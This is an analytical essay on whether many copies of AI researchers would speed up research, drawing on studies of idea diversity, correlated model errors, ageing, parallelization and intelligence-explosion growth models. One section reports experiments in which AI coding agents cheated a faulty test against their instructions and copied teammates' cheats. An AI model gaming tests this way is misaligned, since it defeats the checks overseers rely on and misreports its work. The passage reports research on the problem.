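No automatic check exists for choosing what to study, and copies seem to repeat themselves a lot when they propose research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model produced 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only 200 remained after the researchers discarded any whose text was too similar to an earlier one. Ideas from 4,000 people on one topic would surely overlap too, so the 95% discarded doesn't show that copies waste more effort than people would. The count also depends heavily on how similar two ideas must be for one to be discarded.

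That question is central to a dispute about a larger study. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored the similarity between pairs of lists, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

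Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these scores have no proper baseline. An answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief express different ideas, yet such pairs typically score about 0.7 because they respond to the same request in a similar style. Between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8. The original study's pairs score that high two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. In a new collection of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% still mentioned a river. But the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison.

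Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, write that separate sessions of a model tend to produce less varied ideas than separate people. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares AI-generated research ideas with the same number of human papers from the same areas and finds the AI ideas 7.5% less spread out. That is a smaller difference than the word "hivemind" suggests, but an average distance can miss a narrower kind of repetition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, notes that a thousand ideas might each look new against the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

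The human comparisons give good reason to expect more overlap among copies than among people. But we can't estimate from them how many good ideas a thousand copies would miss, which is what matters for the pace of research.

### Mistakes that different models share

Even if a laboratory buys models from several companies, they will often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines hundreds of models and finds that when two are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. This is more common among models that share characteristics such as a developer, and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares 130 models and also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may train on overlapping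 data or on text from one another's models, though this is hard to check from outside.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%), whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

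In this and two similar tests, ten people's judgments were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The comparison favours people because the tests treated their own most common answer as correct. Even so, a panel of AI reviewers worth only two independent votes is a poor safeguard against AI researchers' errors.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Copies that read one another's work can become more alike than their shared weights make them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

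When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Agents may have learned a working method from the record, as well as inferring that cheating was allowed.

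Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, but it stayed at 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

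The set-up made cheating unusually tempting, since honest code could never pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If a model reliably behaves well in some situation, its copies will too, which is an advantage of copying. With a less reliable model, one bad example can mislead almost the whole workforce, because every copy responds to it in much the same way.

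### Ways to make copies differ

The easiest remedy is to give copies different instructions, but the results are mixed. Rewording the question left Kohli's panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and having the models reason step by step reduced that to 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The answers became more varied by most measures, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0 at best, an increase that could be due to chance.

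Assigned personas did somewhat better in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026). When sixteen agents voted, giving them varied personas raised accuracy from 89.7% to 92.1% on grade-school maths and from 84.9% to 88.9% on a set of science questions.

Copies can also be made to differ by changing their weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made thousands of altered copies of a model by adding small random changes to its weights. Many of the copies were better than the original at one kind of task and worse at others, and larger models produced a wider variety of these specialists. Letting the best fifty copies for a task vote mostly matched or beat standard training methods. But Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, did as well or better on most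 reasoning tasks by leaving the weights unchanged and adding random nudges to the model's choice of words. The gains therefore seem to come from producing varied answers and selecting among them, and are weak evidence that the altered copies had different expertise. Trammell expects that fine-tuning, or letting models keep learning as they work, will eventually make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams, because neural networks are easier to reshape than brains, though he agrees that AI teams are much less varied today.

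Studies of mixing different models seem to disagree, largely because they make different comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. They worked with three small models and, in one of their main tests, compared the mixture with the average of its members. A mixture can easily beat that average and still lose to its best member. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that combining them rarely beats using the best one. Chen also found that a diverse group beats repeated answers from one model when the members are equally good.

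A mixture of models that chooses among its members' answers fails whenever all of them are wrong. In Chen's study, every model was wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, about two and a half times as many as would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. If the best models keep growing more alike, mixing them will help less.

Giving copies separate histories is perhaps the most promising remedy, and the closest to the reply about Ava, whose copies become different engineers by learning different things. In *Nova* (2024), a system that repeatedly planned what to read next and searched for new literature produced 3.4 times as many unique new research ideas as one without those steps. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) compares ways for simulated agents to remember their past. When the agents repeatedly compressed their memories into summaries,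 the variety of their behaviour stopped growing at about 200 agents. When the method preserved each agent's own path, behaviour was still highly varied at 500 agents, although this shows only that the agents behaved differently, not that they would do better research.

Separating agents can also limit the spread of bad habits. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those whose first record had also been empty. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39% of the time.

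Keeping copies different conflicts with pooling their experience and can take more memory. Hinton expects copies to pool their experience by averaging their weight changes, but this makes their weights identical again and so removes the differences they had learned. Variants with their own full sets of weights also need more memory than identical copies, which can share one set. Adapters avoid most of this extra memory use, because a server can keep one main set of weights and apply a different small file of changes for each instance.

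## Minds that do not age

An unaging mind does not lose its abilities or die from old age, so no successor has to rebuild its skill and experience. Human researchers always have their accumulation of experience cut short. Copies of a mind become more varied as they accumulate separate experiences, and each copy's experience becomes more valuable the longer it continues, at least until the mind gets set in its ways.

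Not aging has three parts: not dying, not declining, and not having to be replaced by a novice. A mind can have one without the others. A person who stays sharp until a sudden death at ninety avoids decline but not death. An expert with an up-to-date backup can die without anyone having to train a novice, because the backup takes over. None of the three keeps a mind's knowledge current, so a perfectly preserved physicist from 1900 would need years of study before contributing to physics today.

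### What aging costs human research

The largest loss is probably education. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) notes that a machine can change owners, but every person is born knowing almost nothing and learns slowly. (Charles Jones is a different economist who works on similar questions.) Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows. He calls this the burden of knowledge.

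People can respond by studying longer or by learning a narrower field, and American patent records from 1975 to 1999 suggest they do both. Among inventors who obtained their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, and the average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 people. The microprocessor shows why narrow experts need teams. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip design, so they needed Federico Faggin.

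The same trend appears among the most successful researchers. *Age and Great Invention* (2008), also by Benjamin Jones, covers 547 Nobel prizewinners and 286 notable inventors, whose average age at their great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Part of the rise reflects an older population. After allowing for this in the American data, Jones estimates that the average age at which they became active innovators rose from 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000. They did not make up for the later start by achieving more in later life, so their lifetime potential for innovation fell by about 30%, other things equal.

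The world wars provide a rough test of whether talented people could skip some of this training. Future laureates who were between degrees when a war broke out received their doctorates about two years later than others. They seem to have completed the training late rather than skipped it.

In Benjamin Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth much as a shrinking supply of easy discoveries would, so it may account for part of β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find. A mind that kept what it had learned would only need to study what was new. This would remove much of the burden, but not the other reasons ideas get harder to find.

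*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined how the premature and unexpected deaths of 112 eminent academics affected their collaborators. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. MIT News reports that the decline began only several years after the death, and that projects already under way did not suffer. This suggests that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas more than a source of labour.

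### How much more research unaging allows

Suppose every researcher trains until age 30, counting childhood as training, and retires at 65. If a thousand people start on this path each year, 30,000 are in training and 35,000 are working at any time. If all 65,000 were instead fully trained and never aged, they could all work, and the number of active researchers would rise about 1.9-fold. Abolishing training cannot add more productive years than this without adding minds. With λ at 0.5, progress would speed up by about 36%, and the effect would fade like that of any other one-off increase in research effort.

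Researchers would also save the time they now spend teaching. Any larger gain has to come from accumulated experience or additional minds. If nobody retired and a society kept training a thousand new researchers a year, it would gain a thousand researchers each year, while an AI company could make a thousand copies of an AI researcher in an afternoon.

The value of very long experience is much harder to estimate, because nobody has had a healthy career of two hundred years. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that professors' output rises steeply between the ages of 28 and 40. After 50, those who still publish hold steady at about three papers a year, while the average for all professors slowly falls. So there is little sign that output keeps rising with experience. But paper counts are a poor measure of quality, and any benefit of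 experience may be offsetting declining health, lost motivation or a growing load of committee work. If unaging researchers eventually became twice as productive through experience, the total gain would be about 3.7-fold. That would be very valuable, though far less than a hundredfold increase in the number of researchers might bring.

### Old stars and new ideas

The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, unaging minds could slow research.

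In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 leading American researchers, or "stars", who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper from a star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life, they used software to search the medical literature for other papers on closely similar subjects, and treated each group of papers as a small subfield. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They also found 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars of about the same age who were still alive. They then compared how the number of papers changed in the two groups, leaving out the stars' own work.

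After a star died, their collaborators published about 21% less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The 21% is larger than the 5% to 8% in *Superstar Extinction* partly because it counts only papers in the star's own subfields. Judged by citations, the additional papers were unusually good. Papers in the top 1% for citations increased by about 38%, while papers with few citations did not clearly increase. Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

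Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders directly, since only about three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge the stars. More outsiders entered when the star had been especially eminent, and fewer seemed to enter when the star's former collaborators controlled much of the funding. In the working-paper version, they concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

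This is good evidence that a dominant scientist can keep useful ideas out of a field, but weaker evidence that death speeds up science overall. The newcomers wrote fewer papers in their previous fields, so they did not publish more in total. The researchers also think that the stars' contributions over their whole careers were probably positive. The effect was small and uncertain for stars who died at an advanced age. If the rigidity of old minds were the main problem, one would expect these deaths to matter most, although some of the oldest stars may already have lost their influence.

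Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) tried to measure that rigidity more directly in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, which followed about 1.1 million researchers who had published for at least twenty years. Over a forty-year career, the average age of the works they cited rose from eight years to twelve. Older researchers also criticized other work more often, and fields with a larger share of them took up new topics more slowly, though the study could not establish the cause. The rise in citation age is fairly mild, since the average work cited at the end of the forty years is still thirty-six years newer than the average work cited at the start.

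Cui, Wu, Evans and a fourth researcher published a larger version in *Science* in May 2026. According to Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, it covers 12.5 million scientists and finds that they make more unusual combinations of existing ideas as they get older but produce less "disruptive" work. The measure of disruption depends on how later authors cite a paper:

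D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. The idea is that if people stop citing the earlier work, the new paper has replaced it.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that people have many reasons for citing one paper and not another. A paper with only three citations can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers ignore its references, the third also cites them, and no other later paper cites those references. In their data, 57.5% of papers from Iraq and 56% from Nigeria have positive scores, compared with 26.9% from China, although the average author in all three countries had been publishing for a little over five years. The index is evidently a poor way to compare countries. Comparing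 the same scientists at different ages avoids some of these problems, but citing habits may also change over a career for reasons unrelated to creativity.

Cui and colleagues also argue that American science began to rely on older work because the United States ended mandatory retirement for professors in 1994. Larrègue and Gingras show that references in both the United States and Britain had been getting older long before 1994. In another database, the average age of references from 1995 to 2024 was almost the same in the two countries, at 10 and 9.9 years. France, Germany and Switzerland still require professors to retire, and none scores higher on disruption than the United States. So there is little reason to think forcing older researchers to retire would help much.

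The best evidence that experience can become a handicap may come from the history of physics. Benjamin Jones notes that the age at which scientists made major achievements rose in other fields but fell in physics in the early twentieth century, and was lowest in the late 1920s, as quantum mechanics became established. Much of what older physicists knew became less useful, so young people could reach the frontier sooner. An unaging workforce would probably be most valuable in fields that build steadily on earlier work and least valuable in those whose basic assumptions turn out to be wrong.

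### Longer human careers

Medicine could in principle give human scientists some of the same advantages, by keeping them alive and mentally sharp for longer. Benjamin Jones's model of education shows why this could do more than add years at the end of a career. In the model, an innovator trains until age E, works until age T, and chooses E to maximize

f(E) × ∫ g(a) da, from a = E to a = T

where f(E) is how much a training of that length contributes to yearly output, and g(a) is natural ability at age a. More training makes each working year better but leaves fewer of them.

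Suppose that ability never declines and that each year of training adds the same amount to yearly output. Lifetime output is then proportional to years of training times years of work, which is largest when training takes half the years before retirement. Someone who retires at 65 would train until 32½. Someone who retires at 130 would train until 65, then work twice as long at twice the yearly output, producing four times as much over a lifetime. Training surely has diminishing returns, so the real gain would be smaller, but some people would have time to master two or three fields and could do alone what now takes a team.

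If a treatment for ageing appeared tomorrow, the number of working researchers would grow slowly, only as people passed the age at which they would otherwise have retired. Every new researcher would still need decades of training. Long-lived professors could also hold on to senior posts for a century. Some of the drift towards older ideas may be avoidable, since Cui and colleagues found that researchers who changed institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues cited newer work than those who did not. But people open to new ideas may also be more likely to make such changes.

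### Restoring a younger mind

Uploads would avoid biological aging, but in *The Age of Em* Hanson does not expect them to stay productive forever. He argues that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. He expects uploads to be most productive at a subjective age of 50 or more, and to become less competitive than younger ones within a few subjective centuries. They would then retire, perhaps running slowly at very low cost. At a thousand times human speed, three subjective centuries take less than four months.

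This is a guess from analogy, since no brain has had three centuries of experience. It also combines two problems with different remedies. A mind may lose the ability to learn, or it may learn as well as ever while the world changes. Changes in the world would matter less to very fast emulations. Hanson expects jobs to change during the careers of emulations running at less than a thousand times human speed, while faster ones could finish their careers before that happens.

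The obvious remedy for lost flexibility is to restore an earlier saved state. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, which would leave many states to choose from. Suppose an operator restores a copy saved at age 50 whenever the worker reaches 100. If the restored copy needs two years to catch up with its field, it works productively for forty-eight of every fifty years, compared with thirty-five of sixty-five for the human researcher in the earlier example. This would achieve most of the 1.9-fold gain without any mind running past age 100.

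But the restored copy also loses fifty years of experience, and the same saved state falls further behind each time the operator returns to it. Catching up might take two years at first and twenty after several centuries. The operator could save a more recent state each time, but each would be older than the last and so perhaps less flexible. At some point, training someone new would be easier. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and later scans to be of young people, who learn better.

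Old and young versions of the same mind could also work together. The older version could advise on what has already failed, while the younger one tried approaches that the older one would dismiss. They would compete for computers, though not for a single professorship as humans do. But the study of star scientists who died suggests that having newcomers present isn't enough. If the older version decides which projects get computing power, or reviews all the results, the younger one may avoid challenging it, just as human outsiders avoided challenging a star. The younger versions would need some resources of their own.

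### Models that neither age nor learn

An AI model's weights do not decay, and a backup works as well as the original. A model with fixed weights starts each task on its thousandth day of use with the same ability it had on its first. By default, it also starts with no memory of the previous 999 days, and its built-in knowledge ends where its training data ends.

In 2026, long-term memory for AI agents still consists mostly of text. An agent writes notes on what it has done, software stores them, and a later instance searches them and reads whatever seems relevant. People can read and correct these notes, and any number of instances can use them. But the notes help only if the agent recognizes what will matter later and the next instance finds it. Notes also take up working memory, and they are a poor way to pass on skills that are hard to put into words. A surgeon who forgot every operation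 overnight would benefit from good notes, but would not improve with practice.

The alternative is continual learning, which means updating the weights as new experience arrives. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change that helps it learn one thing can damage another. When a group at Meta taught a language model new facts in 2025, changing all the weights cut its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions by 89%, and training a small adapter instead cut it by 71%. The group's own method changed only the few entries in a special memory layer that the new facts used much more than other text did. It taught the facts as well as the other methods did but cut the score by only 11%. Another common remedy is to mix old training data with the new, which works better but takes more computing power.

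Artificial networks can also become inflexible, somewhat as Hanson expects brains to. In 2024, researchers at the University of Alberta trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks' accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% near the beginning to 77% by the 2,000th task, about what a much simpler model achieves. The researchers largely prevented this decline by continually resetting a few of the least-used units to random values. These networks were far smaller than today's language models, which may behave differently. Still, the result makes Hanson's view more plausible and suggests that engineers might be able to restore flexibility without discarding everything a mind has learned.

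Companies also keep the weights fixed because they test a model before release, and the results would no longer apply if the model kept learning from customers. It could develop harmful behavior or reveal one customer's confidential information to another. Developers therefore usually wait to include what can be learned from customers in later versions. Even if the forgetting problem were solved, current models would still need far more data than people do to learn a new technique.

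Because an AI model is a file, it need not die or decline, and nobody has to train a novice to replace an instance that stops. But it does not yet have the main benefit that a long life brings a human expert, judgment that improves with years of practice. If engineers could provide that benefit, copying would make it much larger, because one instance's hundred years of experience could become the starting point for a million others, which could then pool what they learned.

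### What replacing a model loses

Most AI models are used for only a short time, even though their weights could last indefinitely. Companies usually replace them because a newer model is better, but an old model would eventually become uncompetitive even if new models were no better. It would benefit fully from better chips, but Genewein and colleagues also attribute a threefold annual saving to better algorithms, and much of that saving is available only to newly trained models. After three years, a new model of the same ability could cost as little as one twenty-seventh as much to run. The difference is probably smaller, because some of the savings come from software that also runs old models more efficiently.

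A new model arrives fully trained, so replacing an old one is more like hiring an experienced outsider than a graduate. The new model can read everything the old one wrote, including code, notes and records of failed experiments. But an adapter trained for the old weights will generally not work with the new ones, and the old model's saved working memory is useless to the new model because it consists of numbers that are meaningful only with the old weights. Engineers can train the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but that costs money and may pass on the old model's mistakes.

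People who worked with the old model also lose the benefit of having learned which of its answers to check and how to word instructions for it. If nobody outside the company can run the model, other researchers cannot repeat experiments that depended on it. Some users also become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after many of them complained. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring a retired model back, but the promise does not ensure that customers can keep using it.

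A laboratory that wants to preserve an AI researcher's experience through several changes of model has good reason to keep much of it as text, because each new model can read the notes. However, the old model's weights may hold skills that nobody can write down.

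## Many researchers working at once

A company that owned a million skilled, unaging and reasonably varied AI researchers would still need a million useful tasks for them to do at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research, at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. How much this would speed up research depends largely on parallelizability, the extent to which people can split research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

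Trammell points out that a society with twice as many workers, machines and buildings could double its ordinary production by doing everything it already does twice. Research can't be doubled this way, because a second team that repeats the first team's work only produces another copy of a blueprint that anyone could already use.

The second team therefore needs a different part of the problem, and some problems divide better than others. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could build human-level AI, explains that money speeds up a project most when there are several plausible ways around each obstacle, because separate teams can try them all at once. Money helps much less when work on each sub-problem can't start until the previous one is solved.

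The teams also have to avoid repeating each other's work. This is harder for copies, because they tend to have the same ideas, and harder still for rival companies that keep their results secret. The teams also have to share what they find. If a thousand instances each write a 10,000-token report every day and read everyone else's, together they read about 10 billion tokens a day. A million instances would read a million times as much, because there would be a thousand times as many readers and reports. Beyond some size, most instances would have to rely on summaries and searches, and would miss things.

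Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, argued that two experts "in the same head" are better than two in the same room, because people exchange ideas mostly through speech, while the parts of one large machine could use each other's contents in full detail. Today's AI instances mostly exchange text, so they are closer to experts in the same room.

Finally, someone has to combine the results. Ten changes that each make a program 5% faster could together make it 63% faster, or they could conflict so badly that the laboratory can keep only one.

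### What Moore's law reveals about λ and β

The best-known measurements of what extra research effort achieves come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers.

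Their main example is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on which companies' research spending is included. The narrowest measure for the whole industry gives an eightfold fall, while counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold fall, largely because Intel was tiny in 1971. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

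These figures give an estimate of β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, but only relative to λ, the exponent for duplication of effort. The growth rate of technology is δ R^λ A^(−β). For this to stay constant, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β, so

β/λ = growth rate of R / growth rate of A

For Moore's law, this is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. In the published version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues (2020) put β at about 3 for the US economy, with λ set to 1. The estimates differ so much partly because they measure technology in different units. Transistor counts rose about three-millionfold in 43 years, while the productivity of the whole economy has risen only severalfold since the 1930s.

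*Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents a study that disputes the usual view that ideas are getting harder to find. Over 45 years of patenting by US firms, the study finds, patents per unit of research input increased. Patents are a loose measure of ideas, since firms may have begun to patent smaller advances. Bloom and colleagues also define ideas by their effect on growth, and they remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. But if the difficulty lies in turning ideas into growth, extra AI researchers might invent a great deal without raising incomes much.

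This history provides little evidence about λ because research effort grew gradually. Bloom and colleagues used a λ of 1 for their main results, tried 3/4 as a check, and wrote that economists have "no consensus" on the right value. They also expected λ to be lower when research increases suddenly than when it increases gradually, and copying would increase it very suddenly.

Suppose the chip industry had employed 18 times as many researchers from 1971 onwards, instead of building up to that number over 43 years. According to the growth equation, it would have reached the chips of 2014 in about 14 years if λ is 1, or about 23 years if λ is 0.5. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the need for an 18-fold increase may be only a minor obstacle for AI, since it may be easy to multiply artificial researchers by 20. This seems right for keeping up the present pace for a few decades, but much faster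 progress needs a far larger increase.

With 1,800 times as many researchers, the equation gives a little over two years if λ is 0.5, and seven weeks if λ is 1. The industry could not have made twenty-one successive doublings in seven weeks, since an advanced chip now takes about three months just to pass through the factory.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell objects that the standard models allow this sort of result. A λ below 1 makes each extra researcher less useful, but R^λ still grows without limit, so in these models enough researchers can produce any pace of progress. He gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, with today's tools, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times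 over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever helps people divide, carry out, coordinate and combine research. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is the smaller of R and P, where P is the amount of research effort that this technology can absorb. A laboratory with a P of 100,000 researchers would gain nothing by going from 100,000 to a million. With a λ of 0.5 and no ceiling, the same increase would speed up progress about 3.2-fold.

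This matters most for the argument that AI could cause a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual mathematics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the available computing power. If AI does all the research, then R = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. The growth equation becomes

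dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, growth keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β. Ord notes that this is really a "labour explosion", because the model includes only how much work the AI can do, not any rise in its intelligence. The model is therefore purely a fixed-quality case.

Moore's law, with a β/λ of 0.2, would easily satisfy this condition, while the US economy, with a β/λ of 3, would fail it. AI software seems to be closer to the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates the inverse ratio, λ/β, at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, slightly below the 1 that an explosion requires. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from the evidence on AI itself that feedback could overcome the diminishing returns.

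Trammell argues that even a λ clearly above β would not settle the question, because the outcome also depends on how quickly P rises. He distinguishes three cases.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What automating AI research leads to |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research effort | The explosion that the standard model predicts |
| Faster than the technological frontier, but slower than research effort | A slower explosion |
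| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Perhaps a higher growth rate, but no indefinite acceleration |

If λ is below β, there is no explosion in Trammell's model either, so the ceiling can only make one less likely or slower.

Even in AI research, a company could not escape this ceiling by running every possible experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, far too many to store, let alone test. Trammell describes two limits that are more realistic. The first is that experiments have "serial depth". Some of their calculations must wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but do not shorten each one. The second is that researchers have to coordinate.

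AI instances have big advantages in coordination. They can start with identical weights and the same working memory, and share code and records without years of schooling. Trammell therefore expects P to jump when AI takes over from people. He also notes that AI models presumably won't leave to found competitors, and according to some growth models this would help a great deal. But if instances keep multiplying, their number will eventually reach even a much higher ceiling, and raising the ceiling further is itself a research problem.

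It is hard to deny that some ceiling exists at any given time, but nobody knows whether AI research could absorb ten thousand good researchers or ten billion. Past growth is a poor guide to the ceiling's height because, as Trammell himself believes, a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Chan and colleagues argue that extra researchers could matter a lot, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers as today. This is plausible, but near a ceiling, losing nine-tenths of the researchers would slow progress far more than multiplying them by ten would speed it up.

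To find out, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Beyond some size, extra agents should mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then test whether better coordination tools raise that size, and by how much. Fixing the time helps separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of later improvements. Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT to see which worked independently and which depended on earlier ones.

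The experiment would probably give too optimistic an answer for research in general. Training a model as small as NanoGPT takes minutes and gives a clear score, so agents can try many ideas and discard the failures. Few problems in medicine or economics have such quick and clear feedback.

### What happened when fields and teams grew

The closest thing to a sudden supply of copied researchers may be the Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, since they arrived fully trained. More than 300 settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed in relative isolation and had different specialties, so some American mathematicians suddenly had many new colleagues in their own field while others had almost none. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared how the output of these two groups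 of Americans changed.

The Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' became less productive. They also became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the total.

At face value, this suggests a λ close to zero. But universities had a limited number of jobs and journals a limited number of pages, so newcomers could displace Americans even if plenty of mathematics remained to be done. By contrast, *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that US inventors' patents rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled the Nazis. AI instances do not need professorships, but they could similarly displace one another if a laboratory can run only so many experiments. Because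 copies start with the same knowledge, they would also have less to teach one another than the Soviets had to teach the Americans.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines gradual growth instead, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of the citations. By the time they published 100,000 a year, the most-cited 0.1% received 5.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half had fallen from 44% to just over 20%. The most-cited papers also kept their positions for longer in large fields. Chu and Evans suggest that scientists with too much to read fall back on well-known papers, so new ideas cannot gradually gain a following.

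Citations measure attention rather than progress, and a field might concentrate on a few papers because they are unusually good. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans also concede that the passage of time may explain the pattern. Researchers in a young field may try many directions until they settle on a productive one, which then attracts more people.

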